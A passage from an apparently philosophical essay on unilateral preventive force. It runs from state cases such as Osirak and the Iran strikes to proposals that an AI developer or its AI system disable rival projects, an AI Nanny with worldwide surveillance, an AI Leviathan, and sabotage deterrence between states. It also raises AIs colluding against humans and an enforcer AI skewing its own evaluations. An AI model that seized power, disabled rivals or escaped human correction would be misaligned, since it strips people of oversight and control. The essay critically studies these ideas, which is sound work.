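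A deposit can discourage lies without stopping honest interveners. Suppose A must deposit 200 sacks before storming the dam, and reviewers detect a false claim 80% of the time. If A knows that the dam is sound and wants only the 50 sacks it could make from B's quarry, it expects to forfeit 0.8 × 200 = 160 sacks, which is more than it would gain. If A is honest and 90% sure that the dam is dangerous, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = 16 sacks.

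Authorisation can also help a country share the cost of a war. Countries other than the United States paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved. When Buchanan and Keohane were writing, the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost of its unapproved invasion of Iraq.

Lee's (2005) main objection in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* is that defenders of preventive force must show how a state can be liable to attack for aggression it has not yet committed, and that Buchanan and Keohane do not show this. A careful procedure makes a prediction more likely to be correct, but a court that could predict murders very accurately would still need a reason to punish people before they did anything. The proposal's defenders could reply that preventive force may be justified as the lesser evil even if the target is not liable, but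 they would then have to meet a much stricter test of proportionality.

Lee also doubts that extra safeguards can fix a permissive rule. A ban on striking first is easy to understand and hard to bend, while a rule with exceptions depends on controversial judgements that are open to bias.

Luban's point about what nobody can know also limits the review. Reviewers can find out whether a weapon existed, but not whether its owner would have used it. They could inspect the foundations of B's dam after A had taken it apart, but they could not find out what B would have done over the next ten years if the rifles had stayed in B's barn. The procedure also takes time and warns the target, which may hide whatever the intervener is worried about or finish it faster.

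The fallback to a democratic coalition is the most doubtful part of the scheme. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the Council's veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit", because it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. A coalition that acted anyway would bypass this safeguard, and Russia and China would see it as an alliance against them. For reasons like this, Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of letting such a coalition authorise force.

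### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel's government said Iraq would use the reactor to make atomic bombs and that bombing it after it started up would spread radioactive material. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

The historical evidence suggests that Israel misjudged what Iraq was doing. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

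The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that after the attack, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. It uses the attack to illustrate the political scientist Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox", in which a successful military operation makes the attacker less secure in the long run. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the Iraqi programme, but only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

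Israel's strike probably gained less delay than it seemed to at the time. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for a bomb, and if Iraq had misused it, its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped sending fuel. Defenders of the strike can still say that Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway and finished sooner with a working reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's finding that there was no such programme in 1981 does not rule this out.

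International Security's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes do not always work, though one case cannot show that they always backfire. Strikes may halt a programme for a while, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. An intervener should therefore consider how the target will respond to an attack as well as what it will do if left alone.

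### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The evidence of danger was much stronger than in 1981. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had reported that Iran held more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to the level needed for weapons. That was enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. On 12 June, the agency's board declared that Iran was breaching its obligations to inspectors.

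Officials disagreed about whether Iran was going to build a bomb. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could produce one within a year, perhaps within months. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon. In March, US intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building one, but President Trump later said they were wrong. By Lee's standard, the attack was preventive, since having the material for a bomb is different from setting an attack in motion. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June, so it is hard to call the war a last resort.

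People also disagreed about what the strikes achieved. Trump said they had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead, and Israel counted about 30.

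The strikes also made it harder to find out who was right. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country in early July. In November, the agency still could not verify where the highly enriched uranium was. If a preventive attack causes inspectors to lose access, later decisions about the same danger will rest on worse evidence.

In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) reports that US forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. In March, Iran hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so the war also harmed businesses in countries that had not launched it. A second campaign eight months after the first casts doubt on the claim that the first had removed the danger, unless the attackers had other aims.

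### Ten honest actors

Sometimes any one of many actors could intervene alone. Suppose ten states are each able to destroy a harmless foreign laboratory, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that it should attack. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one attacks is about 40%. With 20 states, it is about 64%.

When any one of several people can take an action alone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It doesn't require anyone to be selfish or even biased, because some people will still overestimate the action's value while others underestimate it. If each of N actors independently has a chance p of mistakenly acting, the chance that at least one does is 1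 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Nineteenth-century Australia provides an example unrelated to war. Many people there could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few could do little harm, and the rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

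The curse is relevant to A even though no other household could storm the dam, because any household could damage it at night. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people who think an action is a bad idea may never develop the ability to carry it out. If A trained guards because it favours using force against dangerous neighbours, the fact that only A can storm the dam is no evidence that A's judgement is balanced.

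### When to defer to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each actor should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. One way to do this is to share evidence before anyone decides. This may work, but it can also take too long or reveal dangerous information.

An actor who can't talk to the others can still correct its estimate of whether acting would do good. It should ask what it would believe if it were the only one in favour, because that is the case in which its decision makes the difference. In one model, an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and everyone estimates its value with some error, on a scale where the typical error is 1. If only one person is able to act, she should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. If two people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and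 if four are, above 1.

Alternatively, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or, if they cannot hold one, imagine how it would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the following year.

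A majority vote is very good at stopping false alarms, but it can also stop justified action. Suppose the evidence is hard to read, so each of the ten states has only a 40% chance of recognising a laboratory that is dangerous enough to attack. The table compares three rules.

| Who must favour an attack | Chance of attacking a harmless laboratory | Chance of attacking a dangerous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
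| Any one state | 40% | 99% |
| At least three states | 1% | 83% |
| At least six states | Less than 0.001% | 17% |

On these figures, requiring three states to agree removes nearly all false alarms and still catches most real dangers. Someone who thinks wrongful attacks are much worse than missed dangers might prefer the majority rule. There seems little reason to let each state decide alone, unless missing a danger would be many times worse than a wrongful attack.

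These results depend on the states making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty intelligence report, they will tend to be wrong together, and three votes will be little better evidence than one. Before the invasion of Iraq, several governments believed that Saddam Hussein had illegal weapons, partly because they had shared intelligence.

The curse also works in reverse, making groups too reluctant to act, when any member can block a decision, as each permanent member of the Security Council can. If each of the five has an independent 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a good proposal, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. Deferring to the Council therefore protects against rash interventions, but it also risks leaving victims without help because of a mistaken veto.

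A group may also have bad motives. Many of the Council members who voted for Vietnam to leave Cambodia were taking sides in the Cold War, so their votes were poor evidence about what was best for Cambodians. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, and there is much less reason to defer to a group when its members are not.

The best-known objection to the principle comes from history. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, treats this as a reason to welcome unilateral action. But Bostrom and colleagues caution that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and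 suggest that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of dissent.

Ellsberg's example supports whistleblowers more than interveners. He gave the public information and let it decide what to do, whereas an intervener takes a decision away from the people it coerces, who also have the most to lose if the intervener is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues mention that a vote might include everyone an action will affect, as well as those able to carry it out. In the valley, this would give a say to the people below the dam and to B. B could not reasonably expect a veto over its own dam, but it could show everyone the plans.

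Before storming the dam, A should show its evidence to C, D and E. If they study it carefully and still think the dam is safe, A should become less confident and keep to measures it can undo, such as a temporary halt to construction. But if they refuse to look because B has promised them cheap water, A has learned nothing about whether the dam is safe.

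## May an AI developer, or its AI system, disable rival projects?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, thinks that the first developer to build a safe and very powerful AI would have to use it to stop every other project before one of them killed everybody, because the developer could not count on persuading everyone in time. He calls an action that achieves this a pivotal act. No law or office entitles a company to do this, and its rivals have not agreed to it, so the company would be an intervener in the same sense as household A. But A can at least show its neighbours the evidence about the dam before it acts.

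### Why the first safe project would have to stop the rest

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that a sufficiently capable AI will kill everyone unless its makers have aligned it, that is, got it to act as they intend. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what human minds can.) Researchers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again. He expects that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thinks they will have neither.

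A careful developer cannot remove the danger by holding back. The chips that AI runs on are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so Yudkowsky expects that two years after one actor is able to destroy the world, five others will be. If all the big developers held back together, they would only gain time until weaker ones caught up, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Building a safe but weak AI would not help either, he argues, because it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

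He concludes that whoever first has a powerful and safe AI must use it to stop the others while they are still few. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI. He says he does not advocate this and that a developer would not actually want to do it. He uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take, though he thinks it slightly overstates the amount. He chose it partly because all the pivotal acts he knows of are too extreme for mainstream politics, and he expects them to stay that way.

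Yudkowsky also denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", because an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop everyone else. An AI strong enough to do so would be like a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design holds. The developer would therefore need to have already worked out how to make a powerful AI safe, which he says nobody is on course to do. By his account, even with permission, no developer could have acted in 2022.

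He says he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense if, as he believes, extinction is otherwise nearly certain. With about 8 billion people alive, even an act with a 50% chance of killing everyone would then cut the expected deaths from 8 billion to 4 billion. But if doing nothing carries a 10% risk of extinction, the same act would raise the expected deaths from 0.8 billion to 4 billion. The case for acting depends on how likely extinction is otherwise, and informed people disagree widely about that.

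The term "pivotal act" can hide this uncertainty. According to an update in the forum discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, people usually reserve the term for a good action that changes the whole situation. A developer cannot know beforehand that its action will turn out well, so it can only attempt a pivotal act and must justify the attempt by the evidence it has. One participant in the discussion says a ten-year setback to chipmaking would count as a pivotal act for someone who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, because it would give researchers five to 20 times as long to work on safety.

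### What has to be true about conflict between AIs

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that nobody could defeat an unsafe AI once it was running. If people could, many reasonably safe AIs might guard against it, much as police guard against burglars, and there would be less need to stop anyone from building one. Whether a guard of this kind would fail depends on three features of such a conflict:

- whether attack is easier than defence;
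- whether the more intelligent side can beat a better-equipped one;
- whether an attack is cheap or easy to hide.

A developer needs to strike first only if attacks are cheap or secret and also favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side. Cost matters because expensive weapons are easier to ban. There is little defence against nuclear weapons, but they require scarce material and complicated facilities, and only about nine states have them. If building a dangerous AI were as difficult and as visible as building a nuclear weapon, governments would have some chance of enforcing a ban.

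People who find these assumptions plausible point out that an attacker can choose where to attack, while a defender has to be ready everywhere. Suppose a conflict could take place in ten fields, each with a 90% chance that defence is stronger. If the fields are independent, the chance that defence is stronger in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so an attacker would probably find an opening in at least one. New inventions would keep creating more openings.

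But an attacker can find an opening and still lose. German submarines did great damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, yet Germany lost the war. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine in 2022 and failed to conquer it. One reply is that most aggressors aim to take over a country rather than wipe it out, whereas an AI might aim to remove every possible competitor. Nobody can test this yet, because it concerns weapons and AIs that don't exist. A developer that relied on it would be using force on the basis of several forecasts, all of which would have to be right.

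### Critch on the cost of the plan

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs to change course and that no weak act by a single actor would be enough. But he objects to trying to get the whole change from one company, person or AI system. In an earlier post, he argued that the harm begins when an institution starts planning a pivotal act, long before it can carry one out.

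Rivals who learn of the plan will fear that the company will destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to perform a pivotal act of their own first. Other institutions will not want to work with a company that sees them as future targets. The company will also have to hire people willing to violate private property and state borders. Critch thinks this should worry the company too, since one of them might leave with the AI and use it against the company in the name of the greater good.

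A plan can therefore increase the danger even if the act itself would reduce it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if nobody plans a pivotal act. A company that plans one has a 10% chance of getting far enough ahead to carry it out, which would cut the risk to 10%. Otherwise, the plan only frightens the company's rivals into hurrying, and the risk rises to 45%. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 45% = 41.5%, which is higher than the 40% risk without a plan. With these figures, the plan reduces the risk only if the company has more than a one in seven chance of getting far enough ahead.

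Critch also thinks it is a mistake to assume the company must do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who can then help with regulation. He calls his alternative a pivotal process. For example, he imagines a far more secure internet, with devices that could shut down equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. With a pivotal process, the world would not have to change all at once. Critch thinks this approach is safer and more practical than a single company's attempt, though he does not predict that it will succeed. When he wrote, he believed that no successful AGI developer was aiming to carry out a pivotal act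 on its own.

### What defenders of the act reply

In a comment on Critch's post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the shutdown devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning chips to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that a vague plan only sounds gentler. This is a fair reply, because coercion is still coercion when more people take part in it. B loses its dam whether one household breaks it or four do. But the number who have to agree still matters, because each of them can refuse, and a false alarm leads to action only if they all believe it.

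Defenders also doubt that governments would do their part. They compare AI with gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more dangerous so that scientists can study them. The dangers of this research are easier to understand than AI's, and there is much less money in it, but governments had not banned it. If a joint effort is nearly hopeless, a company's act could be many times more likely to succeed, and its side effects might be worth accepting.

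They add that developers already have so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter. If the plan in the example raised the risk only from 40% to 41% when it failed, a company would need little more than a 3% chance of getting far enough ahead. The disagreement depends on figures like these as much as on any moral principle, and neither side has good evidence for them.

Another defence compares disabling rival projects to releasing a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. Some people think it would obviously be right to release the virus without waiting for regulators, because many people would die during the delay. The comparison shows that an illegal act could save many lives. But everyone the virus infects gains immunity, and whoever released it has no power over them afterwards, whereas a developer that disables its rivals is left as the only one with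 a powerful AI.

The developer is also unlikely to be able to stop after destroying some chips, because factories can make new ones and most governments would now regard it as an enemy. To keep rivals from starting again, it would have to hold off armed forces, watch factories and decide who may own which computers, perhaps for decades. This is the same problem as in the quarry road case, but on a world scale. The developer could avoid becoming a ruler only if the effects of its act lasted by themselves, or if governments were persuaded to take over the ban. In the second case, it would depend on the same governments whose unwillingness to act was supposed to make its act necessary.

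Yudkowsky now publicly proposes a different approach. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares called for an international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban would leave the use of force to states.

### A developer that is already far ahead

Critch's alternative requires time and several capable actors. But one developer might be far ahead, able to build a safe AI, and unable to get governments to form a joint project that anyone trusts. Refusing to plan a pivotal act is then no longer enough to settle what the developer should do, because leaving rivals alone is also a decision that could end in disaster.

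One suggestion is that the developer should promise to act so that nobody will predictably regret having supported its project or failed to oppose it. It would obey the law, except where breaking it was strictly necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. It would compensate people whose livelihoods it disrupted, and use its AI's powers of persuasion only to make valid arguments for true conclusions. If a laboratory were about to release an AI that would kill millions, and neither the laboratory nor the authorities would listen, the developer could disable that project but not everyone else's.

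This is much closer to defending the people below the dam than to governing the valley. As it stands, though, the promise would let the winner punish people who had not helped it, and if there were two such projects, a bystander would not know which to appease. The developer should therefore also promise to make no threats. The suggestion also requires a more capable AI, one that can understand limits like these, whereas Yudkowsky looks for the least capable system that could do the job.

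The developer still has to know that it is in this position. If its AI really can disable every competitor, that is some evidence that progress is fast, that rivals are close behind and that regulation has not worked. But a developer that overestimated its AI would draw the same conclusion. By Luban's test for preventive war, it would be terrible to have a rule that lets anyone who expects the end of the world do whatever they think will prevent it, even if some of them were right.

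Rivals could also agree in advance to stop when the first of them succeeds, in return for a promise that the winner will treat them well. OpenAI made a partial commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. On Simmons's view, free consent of this kind could give the winner real authority over those who signed. The winner would then lack authority only over the developers it coerced that had refused to sign.

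### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes an "AI Nanny" that would do the enforcing itself, rather than serve as a developer's tool. He wants to delay the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people would begin to transform the world. The Nanny would protect humanity from dangerous technology while people worked out how to make the transformation go well.

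Goertzel calls the Nanny's intelligence only mildly superhuman, though he suggests it might be as far above ours as ours is above apes'. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, against rapidly becoming more intelligent, and against doing anything a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. They would also instruct it to block technologies that threatened its work, to help abolish disease and scarcity, and to give up control of the world within 200 years.

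He argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage, and that people will be less and less able to watch them all. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity, and that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He finds the idea of a Nanny odious, like government, but possibly better than the alternatives. He says that powerful governments could install it together, or that a single party could do so without asking everyone else's permission.

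One fear is that the Nanny would become a tyrant. Goertzel replies that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology. An AI need not enjoy ruling or fear prison afterwards, so it may have none of the motives that make dictators cling to power. This helps only if its makers have given it the right goals. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. If they are right, people would have to solve those problems before they could build a safe Nanny, so it couldn't give them more time to do so.

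### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposes an alternative to a single guardian. Many AIs would pool their power to restrain any AI that tried to dominate or exploit the others, and would also represent the humans who consented to this. He calls this an AI Leviathan, after Hobbes's name for the state. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans banded together to keep would-be tyrants in check.

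In the valley, this would mean B, C, D and E unite whenever A goes too far. The arrangement works only if no member is stronger than all the others combined. The other households outnumber A only while they stay united, and if C changes sides, A's group wins by 17 to 13. Hendrycks warns that power among AIs may be very unequal, and that a Leviathan would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined. If Yudkowsky is right that the first powerful AI will be able to stop all the others, the Leviathan would fail in the situation for which Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act.

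The AIs could also collude against humans. Hendrycks wants to prevent this by making them depend on people, but he admits that people may have little to offer them. One way to make them dependent is to design AIs that cannot work properly unless humans are doing well, though he expects competition to favour AIs that get around such a design. He still thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less risky than one very powerful AI.

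### Can people control an enforcer they cannot understand?

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost asks what would happen if people gave an AI authority over a limited task, such as checking that everyone keeps a treaty. A constitution would restrict the AI to that task, human institutions could override or dissolve it, and its mandate would expire unless they renewed it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. These assumptions are much more favourable than those for a Nanny that one company installs without permission, so if the arrangement fails even under them, the case for such a Nanny is very weak.

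He tests it against six conditions, each of which he considers necessary.

| Condition | What it asks | What Rost finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for the AI's decisions? | Structural failure that requires new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, make it explain itself and penalise it? | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but better technology might help |
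| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions, so that it cannot interfere as it likes? | Structural failure that requires new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of the system cope if the AI fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

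Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability between the AI and the people it governs, whatever the details of the design. Theories of government assume that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds. A diligent citizen can follow even a judge's 200-page opinion. But publishing an AI's reasons for closing a laboratory does not help if no human mind could follow them. He distinguishes this from mere opacity, where people could understand what the AI is doing if they had the tools to see it. If the problem turns out to be opacity, better tools might solve it.

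It would be hard for the AI to earn trust through its record, the way a central bank does by keeping inflation low, because if it stops every dangerous project, nobody can see what those projects would have done. Rost adds that a much more capable AI could predict how people would measure its performance, and could influence the results.

Several safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Suppose an institution has three independent safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. All three then fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if all three depend on people being able to judge what the AI is doing, the chance that they all fail could be as high as 10%. Rost thinks legitimacy, accountability and non-domination share this weakness.

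One could object that the test is circular, because it requires rulers whom citizens can understand and challenge, and an AI defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail it. Rost answers that the same six conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. So not everything fails the test, but the AI's failure on legitimacy still follows almost directly from how he describes it. His findings on subsidiarity are less open to this objection. He expects legislatures to give the AI more and more tasks because it does them well, and he expects it to exceed its mandate during crises and expand further where its boundaries are unclear. This could all happen even if people understood its reasoning, and A's guards on the quarry road could expand their role in much the same way.

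### Would the force build a lawful order?

The order-building condition does not apply to a single act of rescue. If a rival were minutes away from releasing something that would kill everyone, and the rival's government could not be reached, a developer could stop it without first founding a court. The condition would still apply to the lasting ban that would have to follow.

Under that ban, a developer is in a worse position than A, because most developers live under a government and the valley has none. Kant's argument for forcing people into a legal order doesn't justify a company in bypassing existing courts. As long as those courts work, a company that disables a domestic competitor on its own judgement fails the condition in principle, except in an emergency. It would do better to give its evidence to the authorities. Its position is not much better abroad, because other countries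 also have laws and it has no standing to settle disputes between states. A developer could avoid the failure by putting its AI under a public body that could overrule it, but Yudkowsky's argument does not require this.

The Nanny fails as Goertzel designed it. Its inhibition against acting contrary to the wishes of most humans looks a little like an omnilateral will, but the Nanny would decide what people would oppose if they knew about it. This leaves everyone subject to its judgement, with no court to hear complaints. Its makers could add a court, but on Rost's account the court might not understand the cases or be able to enforce its verdicts. Nobody yet knows whether people could ever follow the Nanny's reasoning, so it is unclear whether this is a failure in principle.

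A Leviathan comes closest to meeting the condition, because its members are subject to the same restraint they impose on others. But it represents only those who consent. Anyone else is in B's position, and has a claim to fair rules and a hearing before the Leviathan uses force. The Leviathan could provide both, so it fails the condition only on present evidence.

### Would something milder be enough?

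If Yudkowsky is right that there are no weak pivotal acts, and extinction is otherwise nearly certain, even a very forceful act could satisfy the least-coercive-means condition. On present evidence, though, a developer would fail this condition, because demonstrations to governments, shared safety research and agreements with rivals may each reduce the danger, and nobody has shown that together they would be insufficient. To pass Lazar's test, a developer would have to justify using force rather than each of these alternatives.

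His illustration would fail anyway, as he more or less admits by calling it an overestimate. Destroying all the world's AI chips would harm hospitals, weather forecasters and gamers, most of whom are bystanders who endanger nobody, like the owners of the up-to-date networks that Welchia slowed down. Even among AI developers, a careless one that ignores warnings is much easier to hold liable than one doing safety research. Acting against only the project that is about to cause a catastrophe is therefore far easier to justify.

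Part of the Nanny's mandate is unjustified in principle. Abolishing disease and scarcity may be excellent goals, but the Nanny can prevent a catastrophe without forcing people to cooperate with them. The same limit applies to Huemer's armed passenger in the lifeboat. The fixed 200-year term is also a problem. Goertzel says that if people learned how to build a friendly superintelligence after only 20 years, they could wait the other 180 in comfort. But the coercion would have lost its purpose after those 20 years. The Nanny's designers could fix both problems by narrowing its mandate and letting its rule end early.

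The worldwide surveillance is harder to remove, since the Nanny cannot stop projects it doesn't know about. Whether it needs to watch everyone depends on how easy a dangerous AI is to build. If building one takes large and conspicuous computing centres, inspecting those centres would be much less intrusive. The same question applies to a Leviathan, which might also be unnecessary if ordinary laws and inspections worked.

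### To whom would the power go?

To meet the relinquishment condition, a developer must announce its plan, but a company that announced it was going to disable every competitor would probably be stopped before it could act. Yudkowsky expects pivotal acts to remain politically unacceptable, which suggests that they would fail Kant's publicity test. A defender could answer that people also have to hide good plans from a dictator. But the developer would mostly be hiding its plan from lawful governments and ordinary citizens, who have reason to object to a company deciding their future.

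A developer could in principle avoid this failure by agreeing publicly with several governments on when it may act and who takes control of its AI afterwards, and by giving them the means to enforce the agreement. The unilateral version of the argument includes no such arrangement, so the others have only the promise of a company that has just become stronger than they are, which makes the commitment problem about as bad as it could be.

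The Nanny seems to do better because its makers would build the handover into its goals, but Goertzel has it hand the world over to a more intelligent AI, not to people. This would end the Nanny's rule without making anyone else freer. He also suggests that people might relaunch it for another couple of hundred years if they still had not solved the hard problems, and the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity for ever. A permanent Nanny fails the condition in principle, but a temporary one could meet it if it returned control to human institutions and people could check beforehand that it would, which they cannot do at present.

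A Nanny that cannot easily change its goals is more likely to keep its promise to leave on time, but it is also harder to correct if its makers got those goals wrong. Goertzel tells it to stay open to the possibility that it has misunderstood its goals, and admits that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He replies only "Oops" when he imagines someone discovering, after launch, a fatal flaw that nobody could undo.

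A Leviathan has no set date for giving up power, and it may not need one. A valley council does not have to dissolve itself if its members can vote it out or take back the guards they lent it. Humans would need a similar ability to end the AIs' power by withdrawing their support. Hendrycks worries that people would have little to offer the AIs, which is also a reason to doubt that people would keep this ability for long.

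## May a state attack another state's AI project?

A state has a duty to protect its citizens, and it has spies, diplomats and an army to use against a dangerous AI project abroad, but its authority ends at its border. The American government may close a laboratory in Texas under American law, but engineers in Beijing don't have to obey it. The UN Security Council could authorise force against a foreign project, but the United States and China, which lead in AI, can each veto any resolution against themselves. If one of them attacked the other, it would therefore act without authorisation, as NATO did in Kosovo, unless the attack counted as self-defence.

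An attacker might fear that its rival will lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. That would be like B's dam bursting, since the rival intends no harm and its own people are at risk too. Or the attacker might fear that the rival will keep control and use its AI to dominate other states. That is closer to the case of B's rifles, because the danger depends on what the owner chooses to do. An attacker that fears an accident has a reason to stop its own project too, and the rival has a reason to listen to its evidence. But if the attacker fears domination, the rival can fear the same thing from the attacker.

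### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think rival states can hold one another back with threats. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the AI Leviathan, and others named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum essay, gives the reasoning. A state that rushes to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and threatens their survival if it keeps control. Either way, the others have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain by rushing.

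Proponents of MAIM present it as a description of the position the great powers are already in, rather than a call to attack anyone. According to the forum essay, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". This could mean either that states might do so or that they are entitled to. The first reading is a prediction, which could be accurate without justifying the sabotage.

Governments that rely on such a threat must be ready to carry it out, because a rival won't be deterred by a threat it knows is a bluff. Philosophers writing about nuclear weapons asked whether it can be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do. Suppose that without a threat, a rival has a 50% chance of making a reckless bid for superintelligence, which would do 1,000 units of expected harm. With a threat, the chance falls to 5%, but if the rival goes ahead, the attack that stops it does 2,000 units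 of harm. Making the threat reduces the expected harm from 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 to 0.05 × 2,000 = 100. But if the threat fails, attacking does twice as much harm as it prevents. The threat is a good policy only if the government is willing to carry out a disproportionate attack.

Knowing when to act is also harder than it was with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is hard to miss, but a state might train a dangerous AI in a building that looks like any other data centre. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state that attacks on this evidence will sometimes destroy a harmless project. The threat of attack may also lead its rival to hide its work, which makes the next assessment less reliable.

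MAIM is fairer than Nozick's dominant agency in one way, because several states can make the threat and none of them claims a monopoly. But each state still decides for itself which projects are too dangerous, so the arrangement is not a lawful order. It could help produce one if states used the stand-off to agree on limits and inspections. Without such an agreement, the threat has no end date, so a state that sabotages a rival's project keeps a veto over what the rival builds, even though it does not go on to govern that rival.

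### Spying, sabotage and bombs

*Superpowers and AGI* was published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers what the United States should do if China is about to develop AGI. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect the two countries' rivalry.

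None of the nine recommendations in the summary calls for a strike. One is for policymakers to rehearse how they might block a Chinese AGI project and at what point they would do so. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A third is to create diplomatic channels with allies and with China.

In passages from the body of his text quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes suggests that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the frontrunner's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His "final option" is missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to escalation, though TechRadar's headline presents bombing as a recommendation.

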